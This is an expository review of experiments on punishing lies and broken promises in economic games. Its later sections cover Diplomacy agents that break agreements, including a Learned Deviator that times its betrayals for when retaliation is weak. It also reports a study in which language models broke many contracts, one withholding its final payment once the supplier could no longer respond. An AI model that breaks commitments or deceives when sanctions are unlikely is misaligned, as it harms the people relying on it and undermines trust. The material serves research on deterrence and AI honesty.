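With the strategy method, 17% of receivers also paid to reward a generous move, and 23% did with direct responses. They gave up 2 units and ended up behind the sender instead of ahead. The parameter limits in Fehr and Schmidt's theory rule out dislike of being ahead as an explanation.

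Because everyone played both roles, Brandts and Charness could also check whether punishers kept their own promises. Of the people who deceived their receiver as senders, 11% punished deception as receivers, compared with 41% of everyone else. Most punishers had therefore not deceived their own receivers.

Punishment made deception unprofitable in this game. These are the average earnings that a sender could expect, given how receivers behaved:

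| What the sender announces and does | Strategy method | Direct response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Announces the selfish move and makes it | 10.36 | 8.69 |
| Announces the generous move, makes the selfish one | 8.86 | 6.38 |
| Announces the generous move and makes it | 6.05 | 6.49 |

A sender who cared only about money should have been openly selfish. At least 92% of receivers joined in after either announcement, so a false one gained the sender almost nothing, and even a slightly higher risk of a fine outweighed that gain. The seller in the earlier example has much more to gain from lying, because a believed lie doubles the seller's earnings from 4 to 8.

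Many senders made false announcements anyway. Brandts and Charness expect such messages to disappear in a longer relationship, as senders learn that lying is unprofitable. Their experiment can't show whether the threat of punishment had already made senders more truthful, because every session included the punishment stage. Researchers would have to run the same game with and without that stage to find out.

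### Punishing a false report

Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz made that comparison in an experiment published in 2007. The senders reported a fact that only they knew, and the players' interests were opposed, as in the letter game of Peeters and his colleagues. In one version, the receiver could pay to punish the sender after seeing what had happened.

According to the summary in *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2009), receivers punished considerably more often after believing a lie than after disbelieving the truth, although the payoffs were the same in both cases. The people who very often punished after believing a lie also told the truth very often when they were senders. Everyone else, taken together, told the truth about half of the time, as the standard analysis of selfish players predicts.

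Allowing punishment did not significantly raise the overall rate of truth-telling. Senders told the truth more often than selfish players would, whether or not the receiver could punish them. The extra honesty came from people who disliked lying enough to punish it in others, and these people were present in both versions of the game.

*Enjoy the Silence* itself reports a follow-up with 240 students at Maastricht University. In this version, the sender could also pay a small amount to say nothing, which left the receiver to guess. The payoffs were otherwise 5 and 1, as in the letter game. Students played 50 rounds, changing roles and partners within groups of six. In half of the sessions, the receiver could cut both players' payoffs to zero at the end of the round. The results from those sessions were:

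| | Silence costs 0.1 | Silence costs 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Receivers who punished after a believed lie | over 42% | over 42% |
| Receivers who punished after a disbelieved truth | 18% | 4% |
| True messages, as a share of those frequent punishers sent | 88% | 77% |
| True messages, as a share of those everyone else sent | 52% | 51% |
| Rounds in which frequent punishers stayed silent as senders | 31% | 33% |
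| Rounds in which everyone else stayed silent as senders | 17% | 13% |

A selfish sender would never pay to stay silent, because a message chosen by coin toss hides the fact just as well for free. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz interpret silence as a sign that people want to avoid lying. Telling the truth would usually leave the sender with a payoff of 1 if the receiver believed it, so someone who can't bring themselves to lie may prefer to say nothing.

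Both groups in the table stayed silent more often than senders in the sessions without punishment, who did so in about 10% of rounds. This compares averages across different students, but it suggests that some senders respond to the threat of punishment by withholding information. Silence protects the receiver from a lie but leaves them no better informed.

### Who chooses to play where lies can be punished

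Peeters and colleagues then asked whether people would choose a game in which receivers can punish. They ran eight sessions of 20 students each, 160 in total, also at Maastricht. For the first 60 rounds, a computer randomly assigned students to play the letter game with or without sanctions. Before each of the next 40 rounds, students chose between the two games. Partners and roles changed at random throughout, and nobody knew whom they were playing.

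During the assigned rounds, receivers punished 47% of believed lies and 15% of disbelieved truths. Inequity aversion predicts equal rates, so this result is strong evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. Receivers may still have been reacting to something other than dishonesty. A receiver who disbelieves a true message can blame only themselves for the loss, and may choose not to punish the sender for that reason.

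In the entire experiment, receivers punished only one lie that they had seen through. One likely reason is that such a receiver would have to give up 5 to take 1 from the sender.

Peeters and his colleagues model this behaviour by assuming that a receiver who leaves a lie unpunished suffers a loss of *d*, measured in the same units as the money. Leaving a believed lie unpunished is then worth 1 − *d*, and punishing it is worth 0, so a receiver who always takes the better option will punish when *d* is greater than 1. After a disbelieved lie, the same receiver would punish only if *d* were greater than 5. The model also allows for mistakes, so players sometimes choose worse options, but less often than better ones. The researchers classified a student as a punisher if a fairly lenient statistical test showed that the student had punished more than half of the lies they believed. For punishers,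 they estimated *d* at about 3 in the assigned rounds, which fits the fact that these students often punished believed lies and almost never punished disbelieved ones. For everyone else, the estimate was close to 0.

Punishers made up 53 of the 160 students. The first four rows of this table come from the assigned rounds:

| | Punishers | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Punished a believed lie | 92% | 15% |
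| Punished a disbelieved truth | 20% | 14% |
| Told the truth in the game without sanctions | 64% | 49% |
| Told the truth in the game with sanctions | 73% | 51% |
| Chose the game with sanctions, when free to choose | 51% | 20% |

The 92% in the top row partly follows from how the researchers defined the group. They didn't use truth-telling or the choice of game in the definition, so the differences in those two measures are more informative. As in the other experiments, the people who punished lies were also unusually honest. They chose the game with sanctions in about half of the rounds, while the others mostly avoided it. Students tended to stick with the same game, and both games kept attracting players until the end.

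Choosing to play with sanctions lowered players' earnings. Without sanctions, the two players always shared 6 units, an average of 3 each. With sanctions, the average was 2.50 in rounds where they were assigned and 2.42 in rounds where they were chosen, because every punishment destroyed all 6 units. Excluding the show-up fee, punishers earned €13.06 on average and the others €13.86. Peeters and his colleagues conclude that punishers willingly gave up money to play where they expected more honesty.

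They contrast this with a 2006 public goods experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which participants also chose between groups with and without sanctions. Most avoided sanctions at first, but eventually everyone moved to the group that had them. Sanctions kept contributions high, which made the group richer. In the letter game, honesty only moves money from the sender to the receiver, so it creates no surplus to attract people who care only about their own earnings.

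### Receivers became more trusting, but senders hardly changed

Sanctions had a much larger effect on trust than on truth:

| | Truth, no sanctions | Truth, sanctions | Trust, no sanctions | Trust, sanctions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assigned rounds | 54% | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| Chosen rounds | 55% | 62% | 50% | 86% |

The increase in truth-telling is not statistically significant at the 5% level in either the assigned rounds (one-sided p = 0.052) or the chosen rounds (one-sided p = 0.14). Both increases in trust are highly significant. The assigned rounds are the better test of what sanctions do, because in the chosen rounds different people chose the two games.

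Receivers cannot tell a true message from a false one, so the share of rounds in which a receiver believes a lie should be about the rate of lying multiplied by the rate of trust. In the assigned rounds, that is 26% without sanctions and 31% with them, so the option to punish seems to have left slightly more receivers deceived.

The extra trust may also explain why senders did not become much more honest. The punishment and trust rates are enough to work out roughly what a sender could expect to earn from the truth and from a lie in the assigned rounds:

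| | Truth earns | Lie earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| No sanctions, 56% of receivers trust | 2.76 | 3.24 |
| Sanctions, 73% of receivers trust | 1.88 | 2.20 |
| Sanctions, if trust had stayed at 56% | 2.43 | 1.92 |

Lying still earned more than telling the truth when receivers could punish, because receivers believed more messages than they did in the game without sanctions, and so each lie was more likely to succeed. Had their trust not risen, the same rate of punishment would have made honesty more profitable. At the higher level of trust, receivers would have had to punish about 56% of the lies they believed for honesty to earn as much as lying, but they punished 47%. Lying was more profitable in the chosen rounds too, as Peeters and his colleagues also found.

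The small rise in truth-telling came almost entirely from the punishers. Their rate rose from 64% to 73%, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, while the others' rate barely changed. Peeters and his colleagues attribute the punishers' honesty in the game with sanctions mainly to fear of being punished, an explanation better supported by their statistical model than a dislike of lying. If so, the threat worked best on people who were already more honest than average, perhaps because they expected other receivers to react as they would themselves. In the chosen rounds, non-punishers who entered the game with sanctions told the truth only 42% of the time.

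### Punishing lies and preventing them

There is good evidence that people will pay to punish deception. They punish both broken promises and lies about facts, with fines ranging from 25 euro cents in the Maastricht letter game to $15 in Berkeley. Brandts and Charness cite a study of simulated labour negotiations in which 36 of 66 people playing the union side punished a deceptive opponent once they learned the truth. In a 2010 experiment by Xiao, which Peeters and his colleagues cite, 19 of 27 observers who had lost nothing themselves punished only false messages.

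Not everyone pays to punish a lie. In the letter game, a third of the students did most of the punishing. Participants in the main experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. None of these designs fully separates anger at the lie from disappointment or self-blame.

There is much less evidence that this willingness to punish makes senders honest. The 2007 experiment found no significant change in truth-telling when receivers could punish. Neither did Peeters and his colleagues, though the rise in truth-telling in their assigned rounds narrowly missed significance. Behnk (2017) writes that most studies of sanctions against deception find no reduction in it, but cites these same two experiments as examples, so the paper is not independent confirmation. A bargaining experiment that Brandts and Charness describe had a similar result, though the same pairs played together throughout.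 People who learned that their partner had deceived them rejected more of that partner's later offers, but the deceivers did not make substantially better ones.

Sanctions may still affect honesty despite these results. Peeters and his colleagues treated each of their eight sessions as a single observation, which is statistically cautious but makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Their receivers also punished too rarely to give a sender who cared only about money a reason to stop lying. A fair test of deterrence needs a sanction large or likely enough to make lying less profitable than honesty even when receivers believe the message.

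## Fines, detection errors and evasive answers in human experiments

Three teams of researchers have run experiments that changed the sanction. One raised the fine but gave receivers unreliable evidence of lying. Another removed the fee and varied the chance that the receiver would learn of a lie. The third let senders mislead in a way that nobody could fine. All three found limits to what sanctions can do. Some of these limits come from human feelings, such as reluctance to ruin a stranger, which programs need not share. Others come from the payoffs and from what each player can find out, and these would apply to programs as well.

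### Larger fines on unreliable evidence

*Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error* (2023) reports an experiment with 102 students at National Taiwan University. The sender saw a number (1, 3 or 5, with equal odds) and reported one of those three numbers to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5 and earned the most, 110 points, by matching the true number. In about four-fifths of the rounds, the sender wanted an action 2 higher than the true number. In those rounds, a sender who saw a 3 could raise their earnings from 57 points to 110 by reporting a 5, if the receiver believed the report.

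Students kept the same role throughout but changed partners every round. They played 30 rounds without punishment and then 30 with it. After each round, the receiver saw a signal of the true number. When that number was 3 or 5, the signal understated it 20% of the time, or 5% in one version. An error could therefore make an honest report look inflated but could never hide an exaggeration.

The fine was 18 points, 54 points or, at the extreme, all the sender's earnings apart from the show-up fee. To impose the extreme fine, a receiver gave up 10 points from each of the 30 rounds, and the sender then lost the money unless they correctly guessed the roll of a die. The last column of the table shows the punishment rate multiplied by the fine. For the extreme fine, it uses senders' average earnings.

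| Fine | Fee | Signal error | Suspected lies that receivers punished | Average loss per suspected lie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 4 | 20% | 25% | 4.5 |
| 54 | 12 | 20% | 12% | 6.5 |
| Nearly all earnings | 300 | 20% | 3% | about 39 |
| Nearly all earnings | 300 | 5% | 5% | about 65 |

Receivers punished less often as the fine grew, and senders' reports hardly changed. When senders had a reason to exaggerate, they misreported the number in 51% of rounds without punishment and 49% with it, and the average size of the misstatement stayed the same. Lying fell significantly, by about 7 percentage points, only in the version that combined the extreme fine with a 5% error rate. This was also the only version in which the average loss exceeded 53 points, the most a sender could gain by exaggerating.

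Senders do not seem to have worked this out in advance. Before the rounds with punishment, they expected receivers to punish about 30% of suspected lies, whatever the size of the fine. At that rate, the extreme fine would have made lying a very bad bet, yet senders facing the 20% error rate kept lying about as much as before. By the end, their estimates of the punishment rate were almost exactly right, except in the version with the 5% error rate, where they guessed 11%.

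The researchers also estimate that the fine of 54 made misstatements about 14% larger, and they conclude that moderate fines can backfire. This result is fragile, because the estimated effects of small fines changed direction when the researchers allowed for a more flexible relationship between the fine and the size of the misstatement.

According to the researchers, receivers held back because people mind punishing an innocent sender harshly more than they mind letting a liar off lightly. Receivers did pay attention to the evidence. When the signal matched the message, they punished the sender in only 4 of 553 rounds. They punished 24% of the largest apparent lies, where the message was 4 above or below the signal, compared with 7% when the gap was 2.

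But the fee rose along with the fine, so receivers may have been unwilling to spend that much. Imposing the extreme fine cost them about as much as they earned in four rounds. The two extreme versions test the researchers' explanation better, because they differ only in the error rate. Cutting that rate from 20% to 5% removed most of the risk to innocent senders, but raised the punishment rate only from 3% to 5%. Fear of punishing an innocent sender can therefore be only part of the reason receivers punished so rarely. Some may also have been unwilling to take everything a stranger had earned, even if the stranger had lied.

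Receivers punished innocent senders fourteen times. Seven of these senders had a reason to lie in the next round, and six of them did (86%, compared with the usual 74%). Seven cases are far too few to tell whether resentment explains the difference.

A program has no qualms about innocent senders unless its designer builds some in. Even a program that punished every suspected lie, however, would not have made honesty pay at a fine of 54. Suppose that receivers take every message at face value, and that a sender who wants a higher action sees a 3. With a 20% error rate, the sender's average earnings would be:

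- from reporting a 5, 110 − 54 = 56
- from reporting a 3, 57 − 0.2 × 54 = about 46

The fine is larger than the gain from lying, but honest senders pay it so often that honesty earns less than lying. Even with a 5% error rate, honesty would earn about 54.5, slightly less than lying. With a 20% error rate, the fine would have to be at least 66 for honesty to match lying. This limit comes from the evidence and the payoffs, so replacing the human receiver with a program would not remove it.

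As in the letter game, punishment had a clearer effect on receivers' trust. The average gap between the message and the receiver's action fell from 1.20 to 1.02, and actions followed the true number more closely. The extra trust helped receivers in Taipei choose better actions, because they had been too suspicious before, whereas in the letter game it seems to have left slightly more receivers deceived. But all the Taipei students played without punishment first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The fees cancelled out what receivers gained from better decisions. When asked which game they would play again, 71% of the students chose the one without punishment.

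### Free punishment and a falling chance of detection

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing liars*, noticed that sanctions had mostly failed to reduce deception in experiments where punishing was expensive or the fine was small. They therefore made the fine severe and charged receivers nothing to impose it. Their experiment shows how senders respond when receivers have no financial reason to hold back, but not whether receivers will pay to punish.

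The sender saw the payoffs from three options and told the receiver that one of them would earn the receiver the most. One option was best for the receiver, another was best for the sender, and the third gave both players only €3. The receiver knew none of the payoffs and could accept or reject the advice. If the receiver rejected it, a computer chose one of the other two options at random.

A receiver who had accepted false advice and then learned the truth could cut the sender's payoff to €2. Receivers could not punish honest advice, so there were no false alarms. Each pair played only once, but senders wrote a message for each of three sets of payoffs before learning which set would count.

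At a university in Castellón, Spain, 144 students played without punishment and 244 played with it. Without punishment, receivers always learned the truth afterwards. With punishment, the chance that they would learn it was 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%, and both players knew which. The lower rows of this table give the share of senders who were honest. (The shares for 50%, 25% and 10% detection follow from the researchers' regression estimates.)

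| | Small gain, small harm | Small gain, large harm | Large gain, large harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sender and receiver get, honest advice accepted | €5 and €6 | €5 and €15 | €5 and €15 |
| Sender and receiver get, selfish lie accepted | €6 and €5 | €6 and €5 | €15 and €5 |
| Honest, no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| Honest, 100% detection | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| Honest, 50% detection | 88% | 78% | 66% |
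| Honest, 25% detection | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| Honest, 10% detection | 77% | 67% | 27% |

When detection was certain, punishment more than doubled honesty for every set of payoffs. This is much stronger evidence of deterrence than the experiments with costly punishment produced. The team's 2017 working paper, *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, adds a group in which receivers learned the truth half of the time but could not punish. Senders were significantly more honest when receivers had the same chance of learning the truth and could also punish, so embarrassment at being found out cannot explain the whole effect.

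The researchers expected honesty to fall steadily as detection became less likely. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Let *c* be the chance that an accepted lie leads to punishment, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the receiver then punishes. Suppose receivers accept 70% of messages, as they did when detection was certain. When a lie gains the sender €1, a sender who cares only about average earnings can expect:

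- from honesty, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = €4.85
- from the selfish lie, 0.7 × (6 − 4*c*) + 0.3 × 4 = €5.40 − €2.80*c*

Honesty pays if *c* is at least about 0.20 when the gain from lying is small, and at least about 0.60 when a lie gains €10. If receivers punished every lie they detected, selfish senders would be honest at detection rates of 100%, 50% and 25% when the gain was small, but only at 100% when it was large.

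Real senders lied less than this in some cases and more in others. With a 10% chance of detection, most were honest when the gain from lying was small, although lying would have earned them more. At 25%, many lied for the same small gain, although honesty would have earned them more if they expected every detected lie to bring a fine. When the gain was large, two-thirds were honest at 50% detection, but only about a quarter were at 25% or 10%.

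Behnk and colleagues conclude that people who monitor others could save much effort with little loss of honesty. They suggest that senders dread being punished for deceiving someone, or give too much weight to small risks. They inferred this dread by ruling out other explanations, mainly by asking senders about their expectations, and did not measure the dread itself. The share of senders who said they had thought seriously about punishment fell from 77% at certain detection to 40% at 10% detection, so senders had at least noticed the lower risk.

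When the gain from lying was small, honesty was 10 to 13 percentage points lower at 10% detection than at 100%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that detection hardly matters, because in groups of about 30 senders even a 20-point drop could easily fail to reach significance. The dip in honesty at 25% detection is also uncertain. A simple comparison of the shares at 25% and 10% gives a significant difference only for the small gain with large harm, so it would be unwise to conclude that moderate monitoring works worse than almost none.

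Only 15 receivers accepted a lie and then learned the truth, and just 7 of them (47%) punished the sender, although punishing was free. The rate was the same for believed lies in the assigned rounds of the letter game, where punishing cost receivers everything they had earned in the round. Removing the fee may therefore have changed what senders feared more than how receivers behaved. Behnk and colleagues suspect that some receivers held back because they felt uncomfortable imposing such a severe fine.

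Senders in Castellón could not discover this leniency because they played only once. Senders in Taipei overestimated punishment at first and corrected their estimates over 30 rounds. If the Castellón senders had played repeatedly, some might have learned that lying was safer than they thought.

Receivers may also have relied too much on the threat of punishment. They accepted 33% of messages without punishment and 70% with it, whether detection was certain or only 25% likely. At 25% detection, only about 40% of senders were honest, averaged over the three sets of payoffs.

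A program that maximizes its average earnings and knows the true risk would follow the thresholds in the calculation. It would lie for all three sets of payoffs at 10% detection, however rarely people lied. So the suggestion that monitoring can be cut without much loss of honesty should not be applied to such programs.

Receivers' leniency, by contrast, need not carry over to AI agents. When a fine is free to impose, a selfish receiver loses nothing by imposing it, so a designer can program an agent to punish every detected lie without lowering its earnings. This makes the threat credible in the game-theoretic sense, but only barely, because the agent would earn just as much by ignoring the lie.

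Making punishment profitable can undo this advantage. Behnk and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Xiao in which letting observers punish senders for free reduced deception, but the effect disappeared when observers profited from punishing. Observers could also punish honest senders. Selfish observers who earn money from every fine have a reason to punish honest senders as well as liars, so honesty doesn't protect a sender from them. The same problem would arise with programs.

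### Pretending not to know

The senders discussed so far could only tell the truth or make a false statement that the receiver might later detect. A sender can also lie by claiming not to know the truth. *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication* (Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, 2017) studied this kind of lie with 282 participants in Cologne.

Participants played ten rounds of a game between an adviser and an investor, with changing partners. Investment conditions were good or bad with equal odds, and the adviser learned which with 60% probability. The adviser then sent a message, and the investor decided whether to invest. The adviser earned 8, plus a commission of 3 if the investor invested. The investor earned 12 by investing in good conditions, 3 by investing in bad ones, and 6 by not investing.

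Uninformed advisers automatically sent the message "I do not know". In half of the sessions, informed advisers could send it too. The researchers call this *evasive lying*, because the adviser makes a false statement about their own knowledge. It differs from the paid silence in the earlier Maastricht experiment, where the sender made no claim.

In some sessions, an adviser who misstated the conditions lost 1 if the investor then invested. The fine was automatic, so nobody had to decide to impose it or pay a fee. It never applied to "I do not know", because the investor had no way of checking whether the adviser had been informed. When advisers learned that conditions were bad, they chose these messages:

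| | No evasion possible, no fine | No evasion possible, fine | Evasion possible, no fine | Evasion possible, fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimed conditions were good | 70% | 50% | 63% | 49% |
| Claimed not to know | – | – | 11% | 27% |
| Told the truth | 30% | 50% | 26% | 24% |

The fine raised truth-telling by 20 percentage points when advisers had to state the conditions one way or the other, but did not raise it when they could pretend not to know. In the latter case, direct lying still fell, though not quite significantly, and evasion more than doubled, a significant increase in a one-sided test (p = 0.027).

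Khalmetski and colleagues explain this with a model in which lying causes discomfort, and people differ in how strongly they feel it. Let *D* be the discomfort of a direct lie and *E* the discomfort of an evasive one. Let *R* be the chance that the investor invests after hearing "good", divided by the chance after an "I do not know" that nobody is faking. Without a fine, some advisers evade only if

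*D*/*E* > *R*.

An adviser who switches from "good" to "I do not know" is less likely to earn the commission, so they will switch only if evasion feels sufficiently less bad than a direct lie. In the Cologne sessions where nobody could fake ignorance and there was no fine, investors invested after 89% of "good" messages and 71% of "I do not know" messages. *R* is therefore about 1.25, so a direct lie would have to feel at least 25% worse than an evasive one for an adviser to switch.

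A fine *f* on a commission *π* changes the condition to

*D*/*E* > *R*(*π* − *f*)/*π*,

because an evasive adviser also avoids the fine. If the condition fails, a small fine turns direct lies into truth. If it holds, the fine turns them partly into truth and partly into evasion. The model still predicts some gain in truth-telling, because investors trust "I do not know" less as more advisers fake it, and some advisers then give up evading. In the experiment, investment after this message did fall, from 51% to 39%, but advisers did not fully anticipate the drop. The researchers think this may be why truth-telling failed to rise.

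Was it feelings or money that led advisers to evade? Given how often investors actually invested when both evasion and the fine were in place, an adviser with bad news could expect to gain, on top of the 8 they received in any case:

- from claiming that conditions were good, about 1.85 after the fine
- from claiming not to know, about 1.16
- from telling the truth, about 0.11

Advisers who evaded therefore gave up money to avoid a direct lie, and 80% of them had estimated that a direct lie would earn more. A program designed only to maximize its earnings would have told the direct lie and accepted the fine. It would have done the same when evasion was impossible, so the rise in truth-telling in that case also depended on human discomfort with lying.

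Larger fines would give even a selfish program a reason to evade. Suppose the fine is 4 and both players care only about their average earnings. An adviser who must say "good" or "bad" can do no better than tell the truth, because the fine for lying exceeds the commission. But suppose the adviser can also say "I do not know". Investors do better by investing whenever the chance of good conditions is above one third. After an "I do not know", the chance stays above one third as long as fewer than two-thirds of advisers with bad news fake ignorance, because enough of these messages come from advisers who really don't know. Investors therefore invest, which gives the remaining advisers with bad news a reason to fake ignorance too. In equilibrium, at least two-thirds of advisers with bad news fake ignorance, and raising the fine further doesn't change this.

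Honest advisers then bear part of the cost. When an adviser really doesn't know the conditions, investing earns the investor 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for staying out. If so many advisers fake ignorance that investors stop believing the message, investors miss these worthwhile investments and honest advisers lose their commission. This penalizes honest advisers, as a false alarm does, because investors cannot tell them from dishonest ones.

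Evasion works only because some advisers really are uninformed. In the example with a fine of 4, if one adviser in ten were uninformed instead of four in ten, the minimum share of advisers with bad news who faked ignorance would fall from two-thirds to one-ninth. In Khalmetski and colleagues' model, nobody would evade at any level of fine if investors knew the adviser was always informed. They suggest requiring professional advisers to have more expertise, so that claims of ignorance become harder to believe. A more direct method may be available when the adviser is a language model. If its prompt stated the investment conditions and the receiver can confirm this in a reliable log, the receiver can fine a false "I do not know" like any other lie.

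## Diplomacy agents built to punish broken agreements

Human receivers often leave lies unpunished, but a programmer can write an agent that punishes every one. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested such agents. They found that breaking agreements gave a program a large advantage over opponents that never responded to a breach. Against opponents that punished every breach, the most successful agreement-breaking program they found kept more than 99% of its agreements.

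These are broken promises, not lies about facts, because everyone can see the whole Diplomacy board and nobody has private facts to misreport.

### How the agents make agreements

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on an old map of Europe. Some provinces contain supply centres, and each player tries to own more than half of these centres. Everybody moves at the same time, and units can support one another. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. They are equally strong, so neither gets in. If a second red unit in Picardy supports the first, red takes Paris. Players can also support each other's units, so two players who coordinate have an advantage over the rest. Players negotiate before each turn, but the rules don't oblige them to keep their agreements.

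Kramár and colleagues started with existing programs that played without negotiating. Each program has one neural network for generating candidate moves and another for estimating every player's chance of winning from a given position. In an earlier project, these networks were trained to imitate human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues left the networks unchanged and wrote separate procedures for negotiating, breaking agreements and punishing.

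An agreement in their experiment involves two players and covers only the next turn. It specifies which moves each player may make, and a player breaks it by making any other move. The agents negotiated in one of two ways:

- With *Mutual Proposal*, the only possible agreement is peace. Neither player may enter a province that the other occupies or a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. Peace takes effect if both players offer it.
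- With *Propose-Choose*, each player can send every other player one joint plan, which fixes all the moves that the two of them will make. Each player then picks one plan from those it has sent or received. The two have an agreement only if they pick the same plan, so a player can have at most one agreement per turn.

To decide whether to offer peace, a program simulates the next turn many times with the agreement and many times without it. It offers peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the agreement.

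Joint plans are harder to value because the partner has to accept them too. The programs use a rule from game theory called the *Nash bargaining solution*, which multiplies the two players' gains from each deal and picks the deal with the largest product. Suppose a program and its partner each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. One plan would raise the program's chance to 16% and its partner's to 12%, and another would raise both to 14%. The products of the gains are 6 × 2 = 12 and 4 × 4 = 16, so the program proposes the second plan, although the first would be better for it. Either player might also make a deal with someone else, so the programs simulate those negotiations and adjust the no-deal chances. A turn in Diplomacy has at least 10²¹ legal combinations of moves, so the programs can evaluate only a small sample of the possible plans.

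Negotiation helped the programs win more often when they kept their agreements. Those that agreed on peace won up to 1.56 times as often as programs that could not negotiate, and those that agreed on joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often.

Each agreement specifies the permitted moves, so a program can detect every breach without false alarms. Breaches are much harder to detect when players negotiate in ordinary language, as Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero does, because a vague promise of help leaves room for dispute about whether the next move broke it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them, so its success came more from strategy than from what it said.

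### Agents that break agreements

Kramár and colleagues first tested two kinds of agent that break agreements. A *Simple Deviator* negotiates like the others and then chooses its move as if it had no agreement. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes that its partner will keep to the deal, finds its own best move on that assumption, and breaks the agreement whenever breaking it looks better than keeping it. If the agreement is a joint plan, it specifies where each of the partner's units is supposed to go, and the agent uses this information to choose its move.

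The researchers matched these agents against negotiators that always keep their agreements, running 10,000 games for each mix from one deviator and six keepers to six deviators and one keeper. The Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the keepers, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. The keepers could not defend themselves because they continued making agreements with partners that had broken earlier ones.

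Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of agent that keep their own agreements and react only when a partner breaks an agreement with them, so any punishment is second-party punishment.

The milder kind, the *Binary Negotiator*, makes no more agreements that game with a player who has broken one. That player loses the benefits of cooperating with the Negotiator, much as a dishonest agent loses work when a user stops delegating to it.

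A *Sanctioning Agent* also changes its own objective. Before the breach, it chooses the move that gives it the best chance of winning, *V*(own). For the rest of the game after a breach, it chooses the move with the highest value of

*V*(own) − α*V*(breaker).

The number α, which differs from Fehr and Schmidt's α, determines how much weight the agent gives to harming the breaker. At zero, the agent would ignore the breach, and as α grows without limit, it would try only to make the breaker lose. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1.

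Suppose the agent's best ordinary move would leave it with a 20% chance of winning and the player who breaks the agreement with 25%, while an attack would leave them with 17% and 15%. Before a breach, the agent would choose the ordinary move because it gives the agent the better chance of winning. After a breach, the agent scores each move by subtracting the breaker's chance from its own. The ordinary move scores 20 − 25 = −5 and the attack scores 17 − 15 = 2, so the agent attacks, which lowers its own chance by 3 percentage points and the breaker's by 10.

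The results for the different pairings were:

| Breakers | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Deviators | Agents that always keep agreements and never respond to a breach | Breakers win significantly more often |
| Conditional Deviators | The same | Breakers win two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | Breakers' advantage shrinks considerably or disappears |
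| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents, in the majority | Breakers win much less often than their opponents |

The last row shows that punishment can make breaking agreements unprofitable, but not that it deters anyone. The Conditional Deviator breaks an agreement for even a slight advantage, so it provokes its opponents early. It doesn't anticipate their retaliation because it looks only one turn ahead and relies on a network trained to evaluate positions in games without agreements. To test deterrence, the researchers needed an agent that broke agreements but could adapt to punishment.

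### Learning when to break an agreement

The *Learned Deviator* keeps all its agreements until a turn when breaking one would gain it a lot and risk little retaliation. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

The agent measures the gain from breaking an agreement by how much doing so would immediately raise its estimated chance of winning. It measures the risk of retaliation as either the chance of winning of the strongest partner it has an agreement with that turn or the combined chance of all the remaining players, whichever is smaller.

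Suppose the deviator would have a 60% chance of winning after the breach. If its strongest partner had 5% and the other players 35% between them, the risk would be 5%, because the partner would be too weak to do much damage. If the partner had 38% and the others 2%, the risk would be 2%. The partner would then be the deviator's only serious rival and would have good reason to attack anyway, so a threat of punishment would add little.

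Kramár and colleagues tried various thresholds for the gain and the risk, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in over 40,000 games for each combination. These are the results for the best thresholds:

| | Peace agreements | Joint plans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreements that the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
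| Average turn on which it broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

This is good evidence of deterrence. The same kind of program that gained a lot by breaking agreements with defenceless partners did best by keeping nearly all its agreements when its partners punished violations. Its remaining advantage is tiny. If every game had one winner, an advantage of 1.7% would mean winning about 14.5% of games, while each opponent won about 14.25%. With 40,000 games, chance could easily shift the advantage by a percentage point or two, and picking the best of many combinations tends to exaggerate it. However, the Learned Deviator considers only two features of the game, and a more sophisticated program might find better opportunities.

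The share of agreements kept makes the agent look slightly more reliable than it is, because a player makes many agreements in a game. With joint plans, a game of 100 turns allows at most 100 agreements per player, so breaking 0.3% of them could mean one breach in every three or four games. A single breach can also decide a game. The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke an agreement. This doesn't show that the breach caused the win, since the agent waited to break agreements until its opponents could do little in response.

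The late breaches resemble the last-meeting problem in repeated play. A Sanctioning Agent punishes a breach until the game ends, so its threat weakens as the end approaches. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. They suggest that programs and people both arrive at this strategy because Diplomacy's rules reward it.

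In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) found that language models also break agreements late in a simulated supply business. The models carried out contracts over 11 weeks with a partner program that, much like a Binary Negotiator, stopped dealing after a breach. They still broke between 16% and 90% of the contracts, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier had no more deliveries to refuse.

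### What the punishing agents give up

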